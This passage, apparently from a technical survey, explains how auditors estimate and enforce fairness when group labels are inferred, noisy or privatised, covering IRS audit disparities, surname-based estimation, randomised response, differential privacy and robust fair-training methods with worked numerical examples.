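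Among taxpayers who did not claim the credit, the second sign was uncertain. In the North Carolina data, the true gap among them was slightly larger than the regression estimate, so it fell just outside the bracket.

The IRS selected most claimants for audit automatically, without using race. To find out why the rates differed, the researchers used 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014. These audits showed who had underreported their taxes, including people the IRS would not normally have audited. The IRS audited Black claimants at higher rates than other claimants who had underreported by similar amounts, so the amount of unpaid tax did not explain the disparity.

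The researchers then simulated different rules for choosing which claimants to audit, keeping the total number of audits the same. Some rules used what an audit would find, which no tax authority can know in advance, while others used a machine-learning model's predictions. All the rates below are weighted estimates.

| Rule for choosing whom to audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
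|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest actual underreporting of tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual overclaims of refundable credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of refundable credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

The direction of the disparity depends on what the IRS looks for. The largest amounts of unpaid tax mostly come from people who hide so much business income that they appear to qualify for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black. But large overclaims of credits usually involve a child whom the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim. The weighted estimate of the rate of such errors is 27 per cent for Black claimants and 16 per cent for others. The researchers suggest that lower marriage rates probably contribute, because the rules can prevent people from claiming an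 unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child.

The details of the real selection process are confidential, so the explanation rests partly on simulation. However, according to government documents, the main audit programme for EITC claimants is meant to find people who don't qualify for refundable credits, and the simulated rule with the same aim produced rates close to the real ones. Prediction errors may also contribute to the gap, since it was larger when the rule used predicted rather than actual overclaims.

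If the IRS targeted all unpaid tax, it would find more of it, but the audits would cost more. Auditing a return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Returns with substantial business income would rise from 3 to 93 per cent of EITC audits, so the IRS might have to carry out fewer audits.

Kamath, Ng and Shanthikumar (2024) report that congressional leaders have called for a closer look at how IRS enforcement relates to race. A separate working paper confirmed the disparity in a national sample of people living in certain tax-subsidised apartments. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) published the final study in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*.

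### Correcting an estimate for assumed errors

Instead of limits, an auditor may want to correct the weighted estimate. Wastvedt and colleagues give a formula that works for many rates. For equal opportunity, let w be the group's weighted approval rate among people who would repay, v the overall approval rate among them, and q the group's share of them. Let e₁ be the average amount by which the probabilities are too high among those the bank approves, and e₂ the same average among those it refuses. Then

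error = (v(1 − w)e₁ − w(1 − v)e₂) / q

In the earlier example of 100 applicants who would repay, e₁ was 0.025 and e₂ was −0.1. The formula gives an error of 0.067, the difference between the group's weighted rate of 73 per cent and its true rate of 67 per cent.

An auditor without labels doesn't know e₁ or e₂, so Wastvedt and colleagues propose a sensitivity analysis in which the auditor chooses a plausible range for each and reports the lowest and highest corrected rates. If the auditor in the example assumes that e₁ and e₂ are both within 0.05 of zero, the corrected rate is between 67.3 and 79.3 per cent.

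The auditor can narrow this range by using the group's known share. The probabilities add up to 30, which is the correct total, so any excess among the 80 approved people must match a shortfall among the 20 refused. e₂ must therefore be −4 times e₁, which narrows the range to between 70 and 76.7 per cent. Both ranges miss the true rate of 66.7 per cent because e₂ was −0.1, larger in size than the auditor had assumed. A labelled sample would let the auditor estimate both errors instead of guessing.

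### Using surnames to separate the groups

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* shows how BIRDiE can identify each group's rate without knowing any individual's race. If surname makes no difference to approval once race and place are known, the approval rate among people in one place with a given surname is an average of the groups' rates there, weighted by the racial make-up of those people. Each surname gives one such equation, and there are far more surnames than racial groups, so there are usually enough equations to solve for the groups' rates.

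For example, suppose that 60 per cent of people in the high-income neighbourhood have surnames that indicate a 0.9 probability of belonging to group a, and the lender approves 71 per cent of them. The rest have surnames that indicate a probability of 0.4, and the lender approves 76 per cent of them. If x and y are the approval rates for groups a and b, then

0.9x + 0.1y = 0.71

0.4x + 0.6y = 0.76

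The solution is x = 0.7 and y = 0.8, the true rates in that neighbourhood. This is a regression estimate within one neighbourhood, so income differences between neighbourhoods no longer distort it.

With real data, solving the equations directly can give approval rates below 0 or above 1. BIRDiE uses a statistical model that prevents this and can pool information across places with few residents. It alternates between estimating each group's rates and using the outcomes to update each person's racial probabilities.

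In North Carolina voter records, the true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points. The most popular BISG-based estimate was 24.1 points, while BIRDiE's was 48.5. BIRDiE can still fail when names affect decisions directly or reveal differences within a racial group. For example, Asian Americans' surnames often indicate their family's country of origin, which may be related to the outcome. The paper proposes using data on more specific ethnic groups to reduce this problem.

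### Estimating group shares by quantification

Quantification methods estimate how common a group is in a set of people without deciding who belongs to it. Fabris and colleagues have proposed using them to measure fairness. An auditor estimates the group's share of approved applicants and its share of refused applicants, then converts these shares into the group's approval rate.

The simplest method averages the probabilities in each set. Among the 100 people the lender approved across the two neighbourhoods, the average probability of belonging to group a is 0.592. This method gives the weighted estimate again.

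Another method corrects for a classifier's known error rates. Suppose the classifier assigns everyone in the high-income neighbourhood to group a, so that it picks out 70 per cent of group a and, wrongly, 30 per cent of group b. It assigns 73 per cent of approved applicants to group a. If x is the group's true share of them, then

0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.73

This gives x = 1.075, the same impossible figure as the regression line. The calculation assumes that the classifier's error rates are the same for approved applicants as for everyone, but approved members of both groups are more likely to live in the high-income neighbourhood. Among approved applicants, the classifier assigns 49 of the 55 members of group a and 24 of the 45 members of group b to group a. Using those rates gives the correct share, 55 per cent. An auditor needs a labelled sample of approved applicants to estimate these rates,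 and a separate labelled sample of refused applicants to estimate theirs.

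## What happens to fairness tests when group labels are flipped at random, by error or for privacy?

Random errors in group labels make gaps between groups look smaller than they are, especially when one group is small. An auditor who knows how often the labels are wrong can usually correct for this.

### Randomised response and epsilon

Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965 as a way to ask sensitive questions in surveys. In one version, each person tosses a coin. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. They therefore give the true answer three times in four, so the flip rate is 0.25.

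Local differential privacy puts a number on this protection. "Local" means that the scrambling happens before anyone else sees the answer. A procedure offers it at level ε (epsilon) if, for every possible report and any two true groups a and a′,

P(report | a) ≤ e^ε × P(report | a′)

With the coins, a member says "yes" with probability 0.75 and a non-member with probability 0.25. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. A report can multiply the odds that someone belongs to the group by at most 3. If 10 per cent of people are members, the odds for a person who says "yes" rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25 per cent. A smaller ε gives more privacy. For two groups, the flip rate is 1/(1 + e^ε).

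### Why the observed gap is too small

Randomised response flips labels without regard to anything except the true group. Some ordinary mistakes, such as slips in data entry, behave in roughly the same way. Let R be 1 for people whose label says they belong to the group and 0 for everyone else. The people with R = 1 are a mixture of members and non-members, so

P(D = 1 | R = 1) = P(A = 1 | R = 1) × members' rate + P(A = 0 | R = 1) × non-members' rate

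The same equation holds with R = 0. Subtracting the second from the first gives

observed gap = [P(A = 1 | R = 1) − P(A = 1 | R = 0)] × true gap

The term in brackets is the attenuation factor. For the bank that approves 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men, a flip rate of 0.25 puts the label "woman" on 75 women and 25 men. The bank approves 30 of these women and 15 of these men, so the approval rate for people labelled as women is 45 per cent. The rate for those labelled as men is 55 per cent. The factor is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the observed gap is 10 percentage points instead of 20. The bank fails the 80 per cent rule on the true rates (40/60 is 0.67) but passes it on the observed ones (45/55 is 0.82).

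Random flipping shrinks the measured gap more when the group is small. If 100 of 1,000 applicants are members, the procedure labels 75 of them correctly but also labels 225 non-members as members. Of the people labelled as members, 25 per cent are members, compared with 3.6 per cent of everyone else. The difference between these shares is 0.21, so the measured gap is 0.21 times the true gap.

| Flip rate | ε | Factor, equal groups | Factor, 10% minority | Extra data, equal groups | Extra data, 10% minority |
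|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.9 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.15 | 1.7 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 25 times | 68 times |

An auditor who knows the flip rate can divide the observed gap by the factor, but this also magnifies the sampling error. The last two columns show roughly how many times as many people the auditor needs to match the precision of true labels. With 1,500 people in two equal groups, a flip rate of 0.25 widens the margin of error from about ±5 to ±10 percentage points.

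Dividing by the factor gives the same result as the regression estimate if the auditor first turns each label into a probability of membership. The regression estimate is often too large with real proxies, but here it is correct in a large sample because the label is unrelated to the decision within each true group. The weighted estimate is less accurate than no correction. For the bank, it gives a gap of 5 points, while the observed gap is 10 and the true gap is 20.

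The same reasoning applies to equal opportunity and predictive parity. For equal opportunity, the auditor calculates the factor only among people who would repay, and for predictive parity, only among people who got loans.

### Exact parity carries over, but a tolerance does not

Unless the labels are pure noise, the observed gap between groups is zero exactly when the true gap is. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro prove this in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) for any number of groups and for several definitions of fairness, including demographic parity and equalised odds. Their proof assumes that the classifier doesn't use the reported label.

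Organisations rarely demand a gap of exactly zero. If an organisation allows an observed gap of 5 points and labels are flipped at a rate of 0.25, the true gap could be 10 points for groups of equal size, and 23 points if the minority is 10 per cent of the population.

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, solve this by tightening the tolerance. Let α be the share of people labelled as members who are not, and β the share of people labelled as non-members who are. To keep the true gap within a tolerance τ, the organisation trains on the flipped labels with the tolerance

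τ × (1 − α − β)

The term in brackets is the attenuation factor again. For the 10 per cent minority, a tolerance of 5 points becomes about 1 point. The flip rates equal α and β only when the groups are the same size, so they can't replace them in general. The correction works with any training method that accepts a tolerance for this kind of gap, without estimating anyone's true group.

Lamy and colleagues tested the rescaled tolerance on COMPAS data about 7,918 people, with race as the sensitive attribute and a flip rate of 0.15. It kept the true gap close to the intended limit, with a small loss of accuracy. Training on the flipped labels without rescaling strongly violated the limit, and guessing the true labels first reduced accuracy much more than rescaling did.

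A second test simulated people concealing their group by changing the labels of 20 per cent of one racial group, and none of the other, in data on 3,738 law students. The method again came close to the limit, and moderate errors in the assumed flip rate did little harm. The main results average only three random splits of the data, so they show that the method can work but not how reliably.

Rescaling works for differences between two groups. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) instead estimates what each fairness measure becomes after the flips. This approach also covers attributes with more than two values, flipped group labels on new applicants, and ratios such as predictive parity.

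### Several groups

Mozannar and colleagues use a version of randomised response for k groups. It reports the true group with probability e^ε/(k − 1 + e^ε) and each other group with probability 1/(k − 1 + e^ε). With three groups and an ε of 1.1, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and the labels contain exactly the expected number of errors.

| | Group a | Group b | Group c |
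|---|---|---|---|
| True applicants | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| True approvals | 300 (60%) | 150 (50%) | 60 (30%) |
| Labelled applicants | 400 | 320 | 280 |
| Labelled approvals | 222 (55.5%) | 162 (50.6%) | 126 (45%) |

The flips pull each group's rate towards the overall rate of 51 per cent, most strongly for small groups. With other numbers, the group the bank treats worst might not have the lowest labelled rate.

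The flip probabilities form a table, or matrix, with a row for each true group and a column for each label. Inverting the matrix recovers the true counts. For this version of randomised response, the inverse reduces to

true count = (labelled count − 0.2 × total) / (0.6 − 0.2)

Group c therefore has (280 − 200)/0.4 = 200 applicants and (126 − 102)/0.4 = 60 approvals, which gives the correct rate of 30 per cent.

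In a real sample, the division magnifies chance errors. Mozannar and colleagues bound the error of the corrected estimate for equalised odds by a quantity proportional to C²/√n, where n is the number of people and

C = (k − 2 + e^ε) / (e^ε − 1)

For two groups, C is 1.5 at an ε of 1.1 and 10.5 at an ε of 0.1. For five groups, it is 3 at an ε of 1.1. The bound also grows quickly if any combination of group and outcome is rare. The bound covers the worst case, so an actual estimate may need far fewer people than it implies.

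### When the decision itself uses the flipped label

When a method adjusts decisions differently for each group, exact parity between the labelled groups no longer guarantees parity between the true ones. Suppose the bank has only the flipped labels and wants to bring the approval rates for labelled women and men, 45 and 55 per cent, to 50 per cent. It approves 5 of the 55 refused applicants labelled as women, chosen at random, and refuses 5 of the 55 approved applicants labelled as men, also chosen at random. The labelled groups now have equal approval rates, but some of the extra approvals go to men labelled as women, and the true rates are 43 per cent for women and 57 per cent for men.

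To equalise approval rates between actual women and actual men, the bank has to change about 16 decisions in each labelled group. It then approves 61 per cent of people labelled as women and 39 per cent of people labelled as men, which works out to half of each actual group. The total is about 31 changes, compared with 20 if the bank knew everyone's sex.

Mozannar and colleagues use this idea in a two-step method for equalised odds, with half the data for each step. In the first step, they train a classifier that doesn't take the group labels as input, while limiting its gaps between the labelled groups. Training is a repeated game in which one algorithm raises the penalty on gaps that are too large and another finds the best classifier under those penalties. The result is a random mixture of the classifiers from all rounds.

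The second step inverts the flip matrix to estimate the classifier's error rates for the true groups. It then sets the probability of a positive final decision for each combination of group label and first decision, to equalise the estimated error rates across the true groups with as few errors as possible.

The bound on the gap that remains after the second step doesn't depend on how complex the classifier is, unlike the bound for the first step. The second step lowers accuracy, by an amount the bound relates to the level of privacy. In a test on the Adult data (48,842 people, with sex as the sensitive attribute), the two-step classifier had smaller gaps than the first step alone at every level of privacy tested. It was also less accurate, though its accuracy improved as privacy weakened.

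A related problem is that people may decline to state their group. Mozannar and colleagues show that an auditor can still measure equalised odds from those who answer, as long as both the choice to answer depends only on a person's true group and outcome and the classifier does not use the group.

### Training on flipped labels, deciding with true ones

An employer may have unreliable group labels in old records but learn the true group of each new applicant. In *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019) study how a method by Hardt and colleagues performs in this case. The method adjusts an existing classifier's decisions by group until equalised odds holds.

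They prove that the adjustment never increases the gap for either outcome if two conditions hold. Among people with the same true group and outcome, wrong labels must be unrelated to the classifier's decision. And the flip rates of the two groups must add up to no more than 1, with each below 1. Their bound on the remaining gap amounts to

remaining gap ≤ (1 − attenuation factor) × original gap

At a flip rate of 0.25, the adjustment is guaranteed to remove at least half of the gap when the groups are equal in size, but only a fifth of it when one group is a 10 per cent minority.

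Even a few label errors can cause a fairness correction to widen the gap between groups if the errors depend on the classifier's decision. In one example, the classifier approves 65 per cent of deserving people in the first group and 60 per cent in the second, a gap of 5 points. The records wrongly assign to the second group 15 per cent of the first group's deserving people who were refused. These are only about 5 per cent of all the first group's deserving members, but the error raises the first group's measured approval rate to 69 per cent and lowers the second's to 57 per cent. The method therefore overcorrects and approves only 54 per cent of the first group's deserving members, which leaves a gap of 6 points in the other direction.

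Awasthi and colleagues also tested the method on survey data about drug use from 1,885 people. They guessed each person's sex from two personality scores and were wrong 40 per cent of the time. For amphetamines, the adjustment still reduced the gap between men and women from 8.5 to 7.6 points among users and from 10.6 to 6.5 points among non-users. The classifier's error rate rose from 31.7 to 33.9 per cent, compared with 35.2 per cent when the adjustment used true labels. Wrong labels usually led to a milder correction, which reduced accuracy less but left more of the gap.

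For cannabis, the gap among non-users rose from 5.2 to 7.3 points. Awasthi and colleagues attribute this to the small sample, since the gap also rose with the true labels. In a test on the Adult data, they flipped labels only for people the classifier had misclassified, and the gaps grew sharply even at moderate flip rates.

### Which randomisation is best?

Randomised response usually flips both groups' labels at the same rate. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, ask whether unequal rates would be better. They look for the procedure that minimises the gap in recorded outcomes, such as the share of people who pass the bar exam, between the labelled groups. For two groups, the solution is to

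- replace the larger group's labels with the result of a coin toss
- report the smaller group's labels truthfully with probability 1 − e^(−ε)/2

When ε is 1.1, members of the smaller group keep their label with probability 0.83. The attenuation factor falls from 0.5 to 0.375 when the groups are the same size, and from 0.21 to 0.12 when the smaller group is 10 per cent of the population. For more than two groups, a numerical search finds the best table of flip probabilities.

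This is the wrong goal for an auditor, because the procedure changes nobody's outcome and only makes existing gaps harder to see. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh have to fix the level of privacy in advance, because otherwise the best solution would be to replace every label with a coin toss.

Their argument depends on how a classifier behaves when it is trained on the scrambled labels. They prove that, under certain conditions, a smaller gap in the data leads to a smaller gap in the classifier's decisions. But the theorem applies to the groups as labelled in each dataset. It also assumes that the groups' shares stay the same, whereas the best procedure can raise a minority's share of the labels from 10 to 53 per cent.

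The experiments are more persuasive, because they measured gaps between the true groups on new data. With sex as the sensitive attribute, the procedure nearly halved the gaps on law school data at weaker levels of privacy, with little change in accuracy. The gains on the Adult data were smaller. The gaps probably shrank because the classifier took sex as an input, and training on scrambled labels made it rely on sex less. Scrambling the labels would not make an ordinary classifier that never sees them any fairer.

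Ghoukasian and Asoodeh also compared their procedure at an ε of 1 with two established fairness methods, FairProjection, which adjusts a finished classifier, and FairBalance, which reweights the training data. They made the comparison with FairProjection at equal accuracy.

| Data | Comparison method | Accuracy: comparison, new | Fairness measure | Gap: comparison, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | FairProjection | 86.1%, 86.1% | Demographic parity | 11.5, 11.0 points |
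| COMPAS | FairProjection | 68.1%, 68.1% | Demographic parity | 26.8, 24.3 points |
| Bank marketing | FairBalance | 84.5%, 90.1% | Equal opportunity | 8.6, 3.7 points |
| German credit | FairBalance | 70.4%, 76.3% | Equal opportunity | 19.7, 19.7 points |

A gap of 24 points on COMPAS is still large. On the German credit data, the new procedure also did worse on a version of equalised odds, with a gap of 20.6 points compared with 17.2. Scrambling labels can reduce a classifier's use of the sensitive attribute, but it doesn't replace a fairness constraint.

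### Noise on published totals

In central differential privacy, people trust an organisation with their true labels, and it protects those labels by adding noise only to the totals it publishes. It must add enough noise that replacing any one person's record changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε.

*Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy* (Vologdin, Tao and Gilad, 2026) uses the standard method, which draws noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the noise is the largest change one record could make to the result, divided by ε. One record can change a count by at most 1, so at an ε of 1.1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3 people.

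With randomised response at the same ε, the estimated number of members among 1,000 people has a standard error of about 27. Among a million people, it is about 870, while the noise on a published count is still 1.3. Noise on totals also doesn't systematically shrink the difference between two counts. This noise matters mainly for very small groups and when an organisation publishes many totals that have to share one ε.

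Some fairness measures, such as mutual information (a general measure of dependence), are harder to publish this way because changing one record can change the result so much that it would need a lot of noise. Vologdin and colleagues replace mutual information with a measure based on the distance between probability distributions. Their other two measures estimate how many records would have to change to make the data fair, and how much the most influential records contribute to the unfairness. On 10,000 records from the Adult data with an ε of 1, all three showed a similar pattern across four fairness criteria. These results were averages over ten runs, and a single published figure would be less stable.

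The disadvantage of central noise is that somebody must hold everyone's true group. Encrypted measurement is one way around this.

### Does privacy harm or help fairness?

When noise affects only the group labels used to check or enforce fairness, it makes unfairness harder to detect. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue this in *FedPF* for federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. Their formula for the labelled groups' rates is correct only for groups of equal size, so it understates the problem for minorities. Their training method still reduced discrimination by up to 42.9 per cent in experiments, which suggests that fairness can be enforced with private labels, though with more difficulty.

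Noise can help when a model would otherwise base its decision on the sensitive attribute. In *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked three older OpenAI models to choose a route for a robot delivering confidential documents to one of two equally distant staff members, "Tom, 25 years old, Asian" or "Mary, 55 years old, American". The models consistently chose Mary. When the researchers randomised the names, ages and ethnicities before the models saw them, the choices became more even as ε fell and the noise increased.

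They also prove a limit on the disparity that tightens as ε falls. The proof assumes that the other information is independent of the sensitive attribute, so a bank that randomised race but kept surnames and addresses would not meet this condition. *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy* (2024) examines classifiers that take a sensitive attribute as an input. According to Ghoukasian and Asoodeh, it finds that randomised response can reduce or increase unfairness, depending on the data and the level of privacy.

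Noise in other parts of the training process has a worse record. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh cite several studies in which central differential privacy during training reduced accuracy more for some groups than for others. Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, examine a simpler case, in which noise affects the features, such as income, that a classifier uses. They assume that each feature follows a bell curve and measure how easily a classifier can tell the two outcomes apart within a group:

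separability = (distance between the two outcomes' averages)² / (8 × (variance + noise variance))

In one of their examples, a noise variance of 1 lowers separability from 5.8 to 4.9 for one group and from 4.5 to 1.0 for the other, so the difference between the groups triples. In another, it lowers separability from 11.5 to 0.7 for one group and from 0.42 to 0.38 for the other, so the difference almost disappears. The noise makes both groups harder to classify in both examples, and the second looks fairer only because predictions worsen most for the group that had better predictions before the noise.

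## How can a model be trained to be fair when the errors in group labels are systematic?

Corrections for random flips assume that a person's chance of having the wrong group label depends only on their true group. Errors are systematic when that chance also varies with something that affects the decision, such as income or neighbourhood.

Corrections for random label errors can fail badly when the errors are systematic, as the example of the lender with two neighbourhoods shows. Each neighbourhood has 100 people, and group a makes up 70 per cent of one and 30 per cent of the other. If the lender labels everyone by neighbourhood, 30 per cent of each group have the wrong label. The correction for random flips at that rate divides the observed gap of 46 percentage points by 0.4, which gives an impossible 115 points when the true gap is 10.

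Tightening the tolerance, as Lamy and colleagues propose, doesn't help either. A lender that approves half the applicants in each neighbourhood has an observed gap of zero, which meets any tolerance, but it may still favour group b by about 8 points.

### Guarding against every possible grouping

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, start from a limit on how far wrong labels can distort a group's approval rate. Suppose the number of people labelled as members equals the group's true size, and at most a share γ of the true members have the wrong label. The group's true approval rate then differs from the rate among people labelled as members by at most γ, whoever is mislabelled. In the example γ is 0.3, so a lender that approves half of each neighbourhood approves between 20 and 80 per cent of each true group.

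The first method, distributionally robust optimisation, requires the fairness constraint to hold for every population within a distance γ of the labelled group. During training, the method searches for the population within this distance on which the model violates the constraint most, then adjusts the model to reduce that violation. If each true group is within γ of its labelled group, a model that meets the requirement is fair to the true groups, whatever caused the errors.

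This protection can be very restrictive. Suppose the lender must keep each group's approval rate no more than 5 points below the overall rate. To guard against an error of 30 points, it would have to approve each labelled group at a rate 25 points above the overall rate, which is impossible for both groups at once. The lender could only approve everybody or at most 5 per cent of applicants.

The soft-assignment method uses more information, from a small dataset that contains both true groups and labels. An analyst uses this dataset to calculate what share of the people with each label belong to each group. The method then covers every way of dividing people among the groups that is consistent with these shares, the approach Kallus and colleagues used to measure gaps. For the lender that approved 73 people in one neighbourhood and 27 in the other, this allows between 43 and 97 approved members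 of group a, while distributionally robust optimisation would allow between 43 and 100. The difference is small here because there are only two labels.

The labels can even describe a different trait from the one that defines the true groups. Wang and colleagues give the example of using a person's country of residence as the label when the true groups are based on the language people speak at home.

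For soft assignment, they prove that an ideal algorithm gets close to the most accurate model that satisfies the constraints. But this algorithm has to solve a difficult optimisation problem in every round and produces a random mixture of models. Their practical version, which has no such guarantee, finds the worst possible division of people into groups in each round and then makes one small adjustment to the model.

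Wang and colleagues tested both methods on the Adult data, with three racial groups, and on 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, with three levels of education. They changed the group labels of 10 to 50 per cent of people. On average, both methods satisfied the constraints for the true groups at every level of noise, while a model trained directly on the altered labels violated them more as the noise increased. Both methods also made more prediction errors than that model, and distributionally robust optimisation generally made the most. With true labels, enforcing fairness raised the error rate on the Adult data only from 14.5 to 14.6 per cent, so most of the extra errors came from not knowing the groups. The label changes were random, so the tests don't show how much accuracy the methods lose when label errors are systematic.

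### Putting error rates into the constraint

*Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* presents a less cautious method, which uses the flip probabilities to correct the numerator and denominator of each group's rate, then trains a model under a constraint on the corrected rates. The lowest rate must be at least τ times the highest, so τ = 0.8 gives the 80 per cent rule.

With enough data, the resulting model is very likely to have a true ratio no more than slightly below τ and to be at least as accurate as the best model that meets the same limit for the true groups. The method needs more data if the labels are very noisy or if few members of some group receive positive decisions. Mistakes in the flip probabilities weaken the guarantee. For approval rates in two groups, the guaranteed ratio falls by an amount proportional to the largest mistake.

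The guarantee assumes that errors depend only on the true group, so it doesn't cover the lender. If the lender approves 50 people in each neighbourhood, the corrected number of approvals for group a is

(0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 50) / 0.4 = 50

The corrected rates are equal, so the lender passes even though it favours group b. More precise error rates wouldn't help, because the 30 per cent rate is already exact.

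In one test on the Adult data, the group labels were wrong for 30 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men. The table compares how often the model predicted a high income for women and for men, as the ratio of the lower rate to the higher.

| Method | Accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 80% | 0.31 |
| Constraint on the flipped labels, no correction | 76% | 0.68 |
| Rescaled tolerance of Lamy and colleagues, loose limit | 78% | 0.69 |
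| Rescaled tolerance, strict limit | 35% | 0.99 |
| Corrected rates, τ = 0.7 | 77% | 0.74 |
| Corrected rates, τ = 0.9 | 76% | 0.85 |

The corrected constraint gives better results than the alternatives, but only 24 per cent of people in the data had a high income, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would also be 76 per cent accurate. The paper describes measuring fairness on test data with flipped group labels, which would make the ratios look closer to 1 than they were for the true groups.

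### Training a model so that an upper bound holds

Elzayn and colleagues use inferred probabilities of group membership for everybody and true labels for about 1 per cent of people. By the bracketing theorem, the regression estimate is an upper limit on the size of the true gap if two average covariances have the same sign. The first is the covariance between true membership and the decision among people with the same probability. The second is the covariance between the probability and the decision within each true group.

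An auditor of an existing model can only check whether these signs agree, but during training the signs depend on the model, so Elzayn and colleagues add them to the constraints. They search for the most accurate model whose regression estimate is at most α and whose covariances are both at least zero in the labelled sample. They then repeat the search with all the signs reversed and keep the more accurate model.

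This procedure rejects the lender that approves half of each neighbourhood, even though its weighted and regression estimates are both zero. The search with positive signs excludes the lender because the lender favours group b within each neighbourhood. The search with negative signs excludes the lender because, within each group, the lender approves slightly more people from the high-income neighbourhood.

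The method also rejects some fair models, because the true gap can be zero when the covariances have opposite signs. It therefore finds the best model it can certify, which may be less accurate than the best fair model. Elzayn and colleagues prove that the constraints approximately hold on average if the user picks a model at random from all the training rounds, but in practice they choose the best single model.

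Elzayn and colleagues tested the method on the Florida part of their voter data, training models to predict who voted, again with 1,500 true labels. They limited three gaps in the rate of positive predictions between Black people and others: overall, among people who voted and among people who didn't. For each gap, they tried four limits, from 4 to 10 percentage points. Over ten trials, the average gap on new data was within the limit in all 12 cases.

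The alternatives almost always failed to meet the limit. A model trained only on the 1,500 labelled people never met it, and neither did a version of Mozannar and colleagues' method that used only those labels to enforce fairness. The soft-assignment method of Wang and colleagues met it once, apparently out of only eight cases because its software did not cover the overall gap.

For the gap among people who voted, the new method was fairer and more accurate than the methods of Wang and Mozannar. For the gap among non-voters, it was less accurate but reduced the gap much further. The main comparison covers one state, which Elzayn and colleagues chose because its original gap was the largest of six states.

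### Building a proxy for the constraint

The methods so far take the labels or probabilities as given. *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) instead considers an organisation that has sensitive data and wants to build a proxy for others to use. A lender, for example, could use the proxy to train a fair model without seeing anyone's race.

The proxy should give the right membership-weighted rate for every model the lender might choose. If A is 1 for members of a group and S is the proxy's value, this means

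E[S D] / E[S] ≈ E[A D] / E[A]

for every possible set of decisions D. A proxy achieves this if its average is correct for the whole population and among the people each model would approve. This property, being right on average over many sets of people, is called multiaccuracy.

A proxy can be multiaccurate even if it is bad at guessing each person's group. Suppose the bank approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. A proxy that gives every approved applicant a 0.4 probability of being a woman, and every refused applicant 0.6, produces a weighted approval rate for women of 40/100, which is the true rate. But assigning each person to their more likely sex would be wrong for 80 of the 200 applicants. This proxy works for only one model, and the difficulty is finding one that works for all the models the bank might consider.

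Diana and colleagues focus on equal error rates, for which the proxy must be right on average among the people each model would misclassify. They train the proxy through a repeated game between two algorithms. In each round, one looks for the model and prediction task for which the proxy is most wrong about the people the model misclassifies, and the other adjusts the proxy to reduce such errors while keeping it close to the true labels. The final proxy is the average over all rounds.

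If the proxy's weighted rates are within α of the true rates for every model, then using the proxy in a fairness constraint adds at most 2α to the gap between groups. With an α of 0.02, a model with equal weighted rates has a true gap of at most 4 percentage points.

This guarantee holds only if the proxy's builder knows what kind of models its users will train, such as linear ones, and chooses a type of proxy flexible enough to match the true rates. For error rates, the builder must also either have recorded outcomes for a sample of users' likely tasks or assume that the outcomes follow some rule from a limited class. With a sample, the guarantee covers most tasks but not all. The proof also assumes a program that always finds the model for which the proxy is worst. Such programs are not generally available, so Diana and colleagues use an approximation.

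### Unequal errors and equalised odds

A developer who is given a ready-made classifier for guessing people's groups can still limit the worst possible gap in rates between the true groups. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022) show in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* that equalising those rates between the guessed groups is usually not the best way to do this.

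Suppose 100 applicants would repay a loan, and a classifier labels 50 of them as women and 50 as men. It mislabels four women as men but no men as women, so there are actually 54 women and 46 men. If the bank approves 40 people with each label, the approval rates look equal, but the true gap depends on how many of the four mislabelled women were approved.

| Approved: labelled women, labelled men | Women's rate minus men's if the bank approved all four | If it approved none of the four |
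|---|---|---|
| 40, 40 | 3 points | −13 points |
| 41, 39 | 7 points | −9 points |

Approving slightly more people labelled as women reduces the worst possible gap from 13 to 9 points. Equal approval rates for the two labels are best only when the classifier makes the same number of errors in each direction.

In general, the developer knows how common each kind of error is in the population, but not how the errors divide between people who would repay and people who would default. Bharti and colleagues derive a formula for the worst gap in each case. The formula assumes only that the errors are few compared with the approvals and refusals for each label, which the developer can check. They then adapt Hardt and colleagues' method, which randomly changes some of a finished model's decisions, to minimise the worst gap with as few prediction errors as possible.

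They tried this on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. One neural network detected abnormalities of any kind, and another predicted the patient's sex from the image with an error rate of 2.3 per cent. The second network made errors in one direction about twice as often as in the other. After the correction, the share of real abnormalities that the first network detected could differ between the sexes by at most about 6 percentage points, down from about 10.

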